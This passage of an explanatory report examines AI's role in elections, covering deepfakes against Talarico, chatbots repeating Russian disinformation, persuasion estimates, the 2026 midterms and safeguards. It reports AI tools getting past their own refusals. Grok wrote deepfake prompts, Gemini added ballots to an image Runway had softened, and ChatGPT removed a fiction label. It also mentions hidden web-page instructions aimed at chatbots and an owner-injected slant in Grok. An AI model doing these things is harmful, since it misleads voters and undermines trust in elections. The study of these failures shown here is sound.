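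The real Lewis said that he wasn't the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Lewis called the video "very bad AI" and guessed that somebody had made it from his Facebook pictures and posts.

The video had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to figures from the security company Alethea cited in YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). X then suspended the account. One post eventually passed 1.3 million views, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The real audience may have been smaller, because some of the views may have been fake. Meduza also cites a Bloomberg investigation into fake views on Russian bots' videos from a different network.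 Some of those videos gained up to 200,000 views in an hour and then no more.

Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, concluded with high confidence that the video came from Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agreed. Storm-1516 had used almost the same story in October 2024, when it posted a video of a man posing as a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

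The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, tested how AI tools responded to questions about the accusation. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterm elections the month before.

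The tools almost certainly picked up the claim by searching, because developers can't train and release a model overnight. Their searches would have returned little to contradict it. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October, it found no reports about the accusation from established outlets. Storm-1516 had created this data void by inventing an event that no journalist could already have reported on.

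By that morning it was true that somebody had accused Talarico, but an answer that said so without mentioning that the accuser was probably fake would have misled people.

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt argues that chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is more convincing than her point about reach. Few people would ask whether Talarico had been accused of abuse unless they had already heard something about it, so the tools probably confirmed the story more often than they introduced it. That could still do harm, because viewers who doubt a video enough to check it might otherwise have rejected its claim.

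Nobody has published a count of the voters who saw these answers. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Search summaries reach more people because they appear without anyone asking for them. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about two in five respondents to a political consultants' survey had received election details from a search summary.

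Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots by accident, and the Walz video suggests that the group would have used this kind of story even without chatbots.

### The dispute over "grooming"

Some researchers think another Russian operation does target chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. This tactic, called grooming, involves publishing falsehoods in the hope that they will enter a model's training data or search results.

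NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the network's arguments about a third of the time, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

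None of the chatbots cited Pravda when asked about well-known claims, such as whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine. All 34 citations came in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 such laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations in answers to all kinds of questions, and that the chatbots cited Pravda only when they found no better source.

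However, a data void explains only why a chatbot would use a planted page, not why somebody published it. A manipulator who understood data voids would look for them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is reasonable evidence about the network's aims, but republishing everything is also an easy way to fill data voids without knowing where they are.

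The study better explains why chatbots cited Pravda than why they supported false claims. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the 21 false answers in the study, but it never cited Pravda. Counting links can't show whether those 14 answers came from training data, other websites or ordinary mistakes.

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from differences in method. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers in which the chatbot identified the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also didn't publish its full list of prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

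*Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (Axios, 2024) reports that chatbots spread claims from John Mark Dougan's fake news sites 32% of the time in an earlier NewsGuard audit, conducted in 2024. The choice of prompts can greatly affect such results, and NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which was an explicit request for disinformation. Explicit requests test whether a propagandist can use a chatbot as a writer, which is a different danger from a chatbot misleading someone who asks an honest question.

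### Newer audits

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots, as well as search engines, on 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. All six chatbots corrected that mistake.

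The chatbots clearly debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%, because the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse than it is for most Americans.

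AI summaries did worse than either. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, but Bing's mostly failed to. These failures matter because people may see a summary without choosing to consult an AI.

Some of the chatbots' other answers mixed truth and falsehood. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

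Chatbots can also start citing state-affiliated media more often. In April 2026 NewsGuard found that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims 15% of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time, according to Decode39, an Italian news site. In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited such sources in 4% of comparable answers. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes chatbots citing other outlets that the European Union has sanctioned.

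| Test | What the researchers asked | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 19 claims, including explicit requests for disinformation; 10 chatbots | 32% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network; 10 chatbots | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions; 4 chatbots | 5% |
| NewsGuard, April 2026 | Pro-Kremlin claims; Claude only | 15% |
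| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims, with neutral and leading questions; 6 chatbots | 7% |

These rates don't show a trend, because the tests used different claims and defined failure differently. They may also understate the risk in a case like Talarico's, because NPR used claims that NewsGuard had already checked, whereas the Talarico claim was less than a day old.

Research by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, suggests that fact-checks help AI models reject false stories. He and his colleagues tested models on false stories about which little credible material existed. Abu-Fadel reports that the models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, a manipulator would probably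 have the most success in the hours before the first correction appears.

### When the owner is the manipulator

The owner of a chatbot can influence its users without a data void by adding a sentence such as "mention the benefits of closing the high street where relevant" to the chatbot's instructions, as the shopping centre wanted the council employee to do. Users usually can't see those instructions.

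In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were so out of place. A slight bias in answers about South Africa would have been much harder to notice, and harder still if the owner had trained it into the model, because there would have been no written instruction to find.

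A biased AI assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant's bias affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

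*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants who used the biased assistant moved towards the positions its suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice the bias. Telling them about it before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

The result was more hopeful in the experiment by Smith and colleagues described earlier, where showing people a chatbot's hidden incentives and tactics during the conversation greatly reduced its influence. A general warning leaves users to work out which suggestions are slanted, whereas that interface pointed out the tactics as they appeared. This difference may not fully explain the better result, because the tasks also differed. A dishonest owner won't provide such an interface, so someone else would have to.

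A subtle slant may also give an AI system's owner less influence than these experiments suggest. When Velez and colleagues had an everyday assistant subtly argue against basic income for weeks, it had little effect, partly because the subject seldom came up. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, the researchers chose the subject, so it was sure to come up.

### Older ways to borrow trust

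Propagandists have long tried to get their stories into sources that people already trust. Brandt lists several Russian examples. In 2016 operatives used a false persona to place articles on independent news sites. In 2020 they hired freelance journalists who didn't know who they were working for, and in 2024 they paid popular American influencers. Search engines also returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little authoritative coverage.

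A planted story in a newspaper has to get past an editor, who might call the supposed witness, Zyon Lewis, whereas no editor checks a chatbot's answers. But a chatbot repeats the story only to people who ask, and not always to all of them, while a newspaper prints it for all its readers. When Alyukov and colleagues put the same question to Gemini several times, its answers disagreed, 17% of the time on average, about whether the false claim was true.

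That inconsistency makes the damage hard to trace. Anyone can look up an old newspaper article and demand a correction, but Talarico's campaign couldn't see what Gemini had told each voter. Once a company knows an answer is wrong, however, it can change it for everyone. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had answered incorrectly, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

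### Campaigning for the chatbot's answer

American campaigns now follow chatbots' answers about them, and a lawful industry has developed to help. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched CampSight, a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and issues and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, according to Xinhua.

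Much of the effort to influence what chatbots say can be honest. A candidate who publishes a clear, accurate page about her housing policy so that chatbots will find it is still giving voters reasons under her own name. But if her campaign secretly runs 20 "local news" sites that praise the policy, it misleads the chatbot's users about who is speaking and how many people agree. It also misleads them if it hides instructions in a web page for chatbots to recommend her, because they would take the recommendation for the chatbot's own assessment.

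A campaign's conduct is harder to judge when a chatbot is what misleads people. The Yes campaign might say on its website that closing the high street will raise shops' takings by a fifth, and a chatbot might repeat the figure without saying where it came from. A resident would mistake the campaign's forecast for a neutral fact. The campaign has hidden nothing, and one such answer is hardly its fault. But if it tests different wordings and keeps the one that makes chatbots drop its name, it is deliberately hiding that the claim is its own.

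Campaigns probably have the most influence over chatbots' answers in small races, where journalists write much less about the candidates than they do in a Senate race. A school board candidate may have a website and little else, so a chatbot would have to rely on whatever the candidate published or an opponent planted. Candidates therefore have a good defensive reason to check what chatbots say about them, even if they never try to improve it.

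## From changed opinions to changed outcomes

A school board race can turn on a few dozen votes, so a chatbot that misleads a few hundred parents might decide it. National elections are harder to move. The argument that AI lets malicious actors change them rests on six claims, each of which has to hold:

1. AI makes messages cheap.
2. AI persuades people at least as well as humans do.
3. The voters the operator needs will engage with it.
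4. The change in their opinions lasts until the vote and affects what they do.
5. Opponents don't cancel the effect.
6. The contest is close enough for the remaining effect to decide it.

The claims about cost and persuasiveness are now in little doubt. A model can hold a conversation for a few cents, and the best models have beaten champion debaters at changing strangers' minds in text. The other four claims get less attention, but whether an operation changes a result depends on them.

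### An invented election

As an illustration, suppose 1,000,000 people will vote in a two-candidate election, and an operator runs chatbots to help the trailing candidate. Of those voters, 5% talk with a chatbot, 3% of that group switch candidates, and 40% of the switches last until election day.

Votes gained = 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 600

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 1,200 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. That is enough to reverse a loss by 1,000 votes but not one by 2,000.

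| What changes in the example | Votes gained | Change in margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 0.12 |
| Only 1% of voters have a conversation | 120 | 0.024 |
| 50% of voters have a conversation | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| 6% of those who talk switch sides | 1,200 | 0.24 |
| Every switch lasts | 1,500 | 0.3 |
| A rival's equally good chatbot talks to 4% of voters | 120 | 0.024 |
| A rival's equally good chatbot talks to 5% of voters | 0 | 0 |

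Doubling the reach, the switching rate or the share of switches that last doubles the result. Reach matters most because it can vary most in practice, from almost nobody to half the electorate. The share of switches that last can't rise above 100%, and a switching rate of 3% is already respectable. Lin and colleagues' two Canadian chatbots each changed how people said they would vote by about 4 percentage points, if both were equally effective.

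The assumption that 5% of voters would talk to the chatbot is also the most optimistic one in the example. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot, only 0.88% of the people reached had a conversation. At that rate, an advertisement that reached all one million voters would start about 8,800 conversations and gain 106 votes. To start 50,000 conversations, the operator would need to reach 5.7 million people, more than five times the number of voters.

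Opposition is different because it can wipe out the whole effect, however persuasive the chatbot is. Real opponents also have plenty of money. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, reports in *2026 Elections* (2026) that advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race in less than three weeks of September 2026. A covert operation has some protection because a campaign can't rebut a private conversation it doesn't know about, but the campaign can still offset the effect by winning other votes on unrelated subjects.

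### Why points on a scale are not votes

The example starts with people who switch sides, but most persuasion experiments report the average change on an opinion scale. No fixed rate converts one into the other.

Suppose five voters rate their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100, and vote for the one a chatbot promotes if their rating is above 50. They start at 5, 20, 45, 70 and 90. If a conversation with the chatbot raises each rating by 10 points, only the voter at 45 changes their vote. If that voter had started at 35, the average would still have risen by 10 points, but no votes would have changed. An influence operation therefore changes the most votes when many people are undecided, as they may be about an obscure referendum.

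Changing someone's belief about a policy also doesn't necessarily change their vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, cite research in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but hardly affected people's feelings about a candidate or how they intended to vote. Someone can accept that a candidate was wrong about crime figures and still prefer his party on everything else.

### What real campaigns achieve

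Political campaigns were trying to change votes long before AI, and researchers have measured the results in field experiments. A campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit, call or write to, and researchers later compare them with voters it didn't contact. In a 2018 review, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, and the average effect was again zero.

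Campaigns did change some minds when they contacted people long before election day, but the effect faded. They also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party, so the high street referendum would be an easier target than a general election.

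This record gives reason to doubt that AI will swing elections because it is more persuasive than people. In the expert contests described earlier, professional canvassers moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in paid online chats, yet canvassers' average effect in general elections is zero. Paid chats are therefore a poor guide to how canvassers affect votes, and there is no obvious reason why they would be a better guide for AI. The comparison is inexact because the contests were about policies, not candidates. An AI with nearly twice the canvassers' effect in chats might also have some effect in real elections. Nobody has run the field experiment that would settle this.

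Political advertising has a very small effect on turnout. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an eight-month experiment before the 2020 US presidential election, in which 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 advertisements, mostly attacking Donald Trump. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Simon and Altay also describe an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the same election. Removing them made no detectable difference to turnout or to how people felt about the candidates.

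The best-known covert operation, the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, had no clear effect on voters either. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to their Twitter data to see who could have come across posts from the agency's accounts posing as Americans. Exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But the study was correlational, covered only Twitter, and could have missed a small effect.

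The first big elections with cheap generative AI, in 2024, fit the pattern. Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024) found little clear evidence that deepfakes and AI misinformation had made a difference in the United States. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a congressional candidate in Pennsylvania used a fully synthetic telephone caller. According to the Social Science Research Council, none of these campaigns succeeded, but long-shot candidates would probably have lost anyway, so their defeats are weak evidence that the tools don't work. Many election deepfakes weren't meant to fool anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* mentions a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

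### The sceptics

Simon and Altay conclude that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections, and they say they expected this before 2024. Voters come to an election with party loyalties that often go back to childhood, and with views about the economy and about who is on their side. A new message has to compete with all of that and with everything else on their screens. People also tend to think others are more gullible than themselves, which may help explain why fears about AI misinformation spread so easily. Simon and Altay think politicians willing to lie in public did more damage in the 2023 and 2024 elections than AI did.

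Many AI specialists are more worried. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. The ratings placed false information among the five risks with the most severe expected harm over the next five years. That category covers much more than elections, and the ratings are informed guesses. Political scientists deserve more weight on how people vote, because knowing a lot about language models doesn't tell anyone how voters choose a candidate.

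Still, Simon and Altay rely mostly on evidence about advertisements, leaflets and short visits, and they wrote before AI had beaten expert persuaders. Their doubts about how persuasive AI can be have held up less well than their doubts about whether anyone will listen. Their critics have two replies that don't depend on AI becoming more persuasive.

#### Assistants and companions

An operator who has to interrupt people will start few conversations, but many people already talk to AI. Drozdiak cites a Pew Research Center finding that roughly half of American adults use chatbots. Some people also talk every day to an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. If half the voters in the invented election had a persuasive conversation with software they already used, the margin would change by 1.2 points, which is enough to decide many elections. Chen and colleagues thought in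 2025 that chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it was so difficult to expose enough people to them, but they expected the risk to grow as chatbot use grew.

This reply works better for some manipulators than for others. A company that owns a popular assistant could reach half the electorate. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest campaign can't influence those conversations unless it gains control of the assistant or plants claims where the assistant will find them.

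The conversations also have to be about politics. Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, examined two collections of chatbot queries and found that between 5% and 18% were political, as Bode and Groome report. In most of those, people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer asked whom to vote for. In the 2026 election, 8% of American adults used a chatbot for information about it. Even if all of them had met a persuasive chatbot working for the same side, that reach would change the margin in the invented election by only 0.19 points. An assistant could raise politics itself, but in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant that did so whenever it was relevant had almost no effect.

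#### Close contests

George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have become president, so the 600 votes in the invented election would have been more than enough.

But nobody knew in advance that Florida would be so close. Suppose polls show two candidates tied, and the final margin in such races varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A 0.12-point shift in the margin changes the winner only if the candidate it helps would otherwise have lost by less than 0.12 points.

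Chance of changing the winner ≈ 0.12 × 0.4 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.2%

(0.4 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre.) One operation of this size is therefore unlikely to change the outcome of a race. An operator who ran it in 50 such races, with independent results, would have a 45% chance of changing the outcome of at least one. That would take 2.5 million conversations if each race had a million voters, and the operator couldn't choose which race to change. But a government that wants a slightly friendlier legislature, and doesn't much care which seats change, might find those odds attractive. This seems a better reason for concern than the idea that someone could use AI to win a particular election.

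### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national elections in which US campaigns used AI-generated advertising on a large scale. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, which cost about $20 million to show. By early September, it had found at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua reported that the count reached 220 advertisements in October, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave that figure as the final total and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

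The Wesleyan researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff check videos for signs of AI. They call their figures an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace and no federal rule requires advertisers to disclose them. In September, 69% of the advertisements they had identified had no disclaimer.

Most of the money went on air time. The tracking firm AdImpact counted $11.2 billion in political advertising by late October (Hamrick, 2026, *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy*), so advertisements made with AI accounted for less than 2% of it.

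Foreign governments were active too. People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russian operators were trying to discredit members of Congress who had supported Ukraine, while Chinese operators focused on races that mattered for policy towards China. Iran tried to undermine faith in the electoral system. The same people had seen no evidence of foreign attempts to interfere with voting equipment or vote counts.

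James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a target of both kinds of campaign. The Republican Party's Senate committee made a video in which a synthetic Talarico read out social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the label "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. PolitiFact (2026) reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI-generated advertisements mocking him within several days. The Russian video that falsely accused him of sexual assault appeared later, during early voting.

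Talarico won, although *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. It also reports that Republicans, whose side had used AI advertisements most, suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) similarly concluded that the foreign operations did not seem to sway voters.

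### What the results can't rule out

These results are good evidence against a large effect, because Talarico would probably have lost if deepfakes could reliably ruin a candidate's chances. The results are much weaker evidence against a small effect, because nobody knows how he would have done without the fakes. The attacks may have reduced his winning margin, or increased it by bringing him sympathy and donations.

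Republican losses do not show that the party's AI advertisements failed, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and the advertisements might have saved a few. Winning is equally weak evidence that AI content worked. As NPR (2024) reported, the Golkar party posted a video before Indonesia's 2024 election in which an AI version of the dead dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates, and Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards. He might easily have won without the video.

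A small effect would also be almost impossible to detect. A pollster would need to survey more than five million voters in places where the operation ran, and as many in otherwise identical places where it didn't, to reliably detect a 0.12-point change in the margin. Ordinary polls, with a thousand or so respondents, can miss a change 20 times as large.

Some operations weren't meant to change particular races. Drozdiak points out that a campaign might aim to weaken American support for Ukraine, and Senate results wouldn't show whether it had succeeded. Other operations may have gone unnoticed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes researchers' knowledge of AI in the 2024 election as coming from "glimpses", and private conversations with chatbots are harder to see than advertisements.

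The midterms mainly tested AI video, while the strongest laboratory evidence is about long conversations. Nobody has reported an operation that held such conversations with 5% of any state's voters, so the most worrying method remains largely untested in a real election. Campaigns are also still learning. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered during these elections will help aim future advertisements at very specific audiences, though experiments so far have found little benefit from personalising political messages.

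### Harm without persuasion

An operator can damage an election without changing how anyone votes, and in that case the six claims hardly matter.

#### Distrust

In 2025 an AI-generated image showing false election results circulated in Utah before the polls closed. Deidre Henderson, the lieutenant governor, warned voters not to be fooled by it, according to Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Even if a forgery like that changes no votes, some of the losing side may suspect that the official count is false if it differs from the forged one.

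Experts who spoke to CNA after the midterms thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. One observer of the 2024 elections told NPR that information had become so polluted that it reached a point "where people just started to give up." Making people doubt everything may also be easier than making them believe a particular claim, because it reinforces a tendency they already have. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news.

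It is unclear how much AI has added to this distrust. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a March 2026 Marist University poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. The poll shows that people are worried, but not whether AI content caused the worry. News coverage and expert warnings may have contributed as much to it as AI content has, and Simon and Altay argue that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

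#### Harassment

Harassment can change an outcome by making someone quit or stay silent. If a candidate withdraws, an election official resigns or a journalist drops a story, voters have a different choice or less information, even though nobody has persuaded them of anything. The operator needs to affect only one person. Some of the dissidents targeted in the Chinese campaigns reportedly posted less or stopped posting.

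AI makes this kind of intimidation easier. One person can now produce hundreds of differently worded threats, or a convincing video of something shameful that never happened. The harm also reaches people who aren't running for office, such as Zyon Lewis, after somebody used his name and a likeness of him to accuse his former teacher of abuse. The people who give up under this pressure are hard to count, since many never explain why they left and some never stand for office.

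#### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help guilty people by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at Detroit's airport. The photograph was real, and thousands of people had attended.

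The tactic works even on people who reason carefully. Suppose a video shows a councillor in the high street town taking an envelope of cash. Before it appeared, residents thought there was a 10% chance that he took bribes. There is a 20% chance that somebody would catch him on film if he does, and a 0.1% chance that somebody would fake such a video if he doesn't.

Chance that he is guilty = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 96%

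Now suppose that AI makes fakes so easy that 5% of innocent councillors have to deal with one.

Chance that he is guilty = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 31%

The same video that was once near proof is now only grounds for suspicion. The councillor didn't have to make a fake, reach an audience or argue well, because other people's fakes had already weakened trust in video. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worried before the midterms that voters would start to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes.

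Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of real political scandals and then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When participants had read about the scandal, the false denial won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. When they had seen video evidence, the denial made little difference. The researchers collected their data before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence, so video may no longer protect against false denials as well as it did.

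## Safeguards and their limits

Safeguards can interrupt an influence operation at any step, from when the operator first asks a model for help to when the victim approves a payment. Most safeguards work at only one step, so even a good one can leave the operator several other ways to succeed.

### At the model

Providers can refuse harmful requests and monitor accounts. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI's refusal did not stop the operation, but the company's records exposed it. Refusals also vary between products, and recent tests with election images show how easily people can get round them.

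Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to make fake evidence of election fraud with popular AI tools. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), every tool produced some convincing fakes, including a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters and a depiction of a police-style raid on a voter registration drive.

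The researchers had also asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for such images. Study co-author Lawrence Norden said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that most refused but Grok wrote them. In its reply, Grok pointed out that its rules didn't list election disinformation as a forbidden activity.

Some tools refused only part of a request. When the researchers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. A slower version of ChatGPT would only produce a fake Homeland Security memo if it was labeled as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request.

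By October, OpenAI had fixed this, and ChatGPT answered such prompts with cartoons. Safeguards on other tools had weakened. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Of the six image generators retested, only one company's showed real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026).

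These tests measure what the tools will make, not whether anyone would see or believe it. But OpenAI's improvement within a few months suggests that much of the problem comes from company policy rather than technology.

#### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

Some companies test new models for dangerous abilities and promise extra protections once a model crosses a set threshold. OpenAI's original 2023 framework included persuasion among these abilities, but the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

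OpenAI tracks a risk under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company now handles persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The announcement doesn't explain which criterion persuasion failed. The last one seems most likely, since people can correct a rumour but not undo the release of an engineered virus. However, a country can't easily rerun an election either, and persuasion is easier to measure than many other risks. Some critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the risks it was still researching.

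The change matters because OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a "High" level of a tracked ability, whereas investigations of misuse begin only once people are using the model.

OpenAI returned to the subject in 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework includes harmful manipulation among the main risks it covers. OpenAI still uses its older framework to manage the dangers it considers most serious.

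Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). To test for this, its researchers compare people who talk with a model instructed to steer them, people who talk with a model not explicitly instructed to, and people who use no AI. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory".

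Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to release a model that crosses the threshold if it judges that its protections have made the remaining risk acceptable. The company may take into account that rival models are just as capable and have few protections, because its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company did this, the least careful one would determine how much protection the others considered necessary.

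An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little external accountability. The same is true of most of the industry. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary.

#### Why not ban persuasion?

A provider could train its models to refuse all requests to change people's minds. That would stop the shopping centre's secret chatbot, but also the Yes campaign's labelled one, a charity's appeal for donations and a clinic's chatbot that helps people give up smoking. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) worries that campaigns' chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse, but a campaign can address these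 risks without giving up chatbots.

The request "Write five reasons to close the high street" doesn't show whether the answer will appear under a campaign's name or under the names of five invented residents. A ban on such requests would favour people who could afford human staff, and it wouldn't affect anyone running an open-weight model. Providers do better to target deception when an account's instructions or behaviour reveal it.

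### On the way to the audience

Once an operator has the material, platforms can still limit how far it spreads. Schroeder and colleagues favour looking for accounts that behave too much alike, because nobody then has to judge whether a post is true. This method misses AI accounts that vary their behaviour, and it can mistake real supporters for a coordinated operation, for example when a campaign emails all its members on the same evening.

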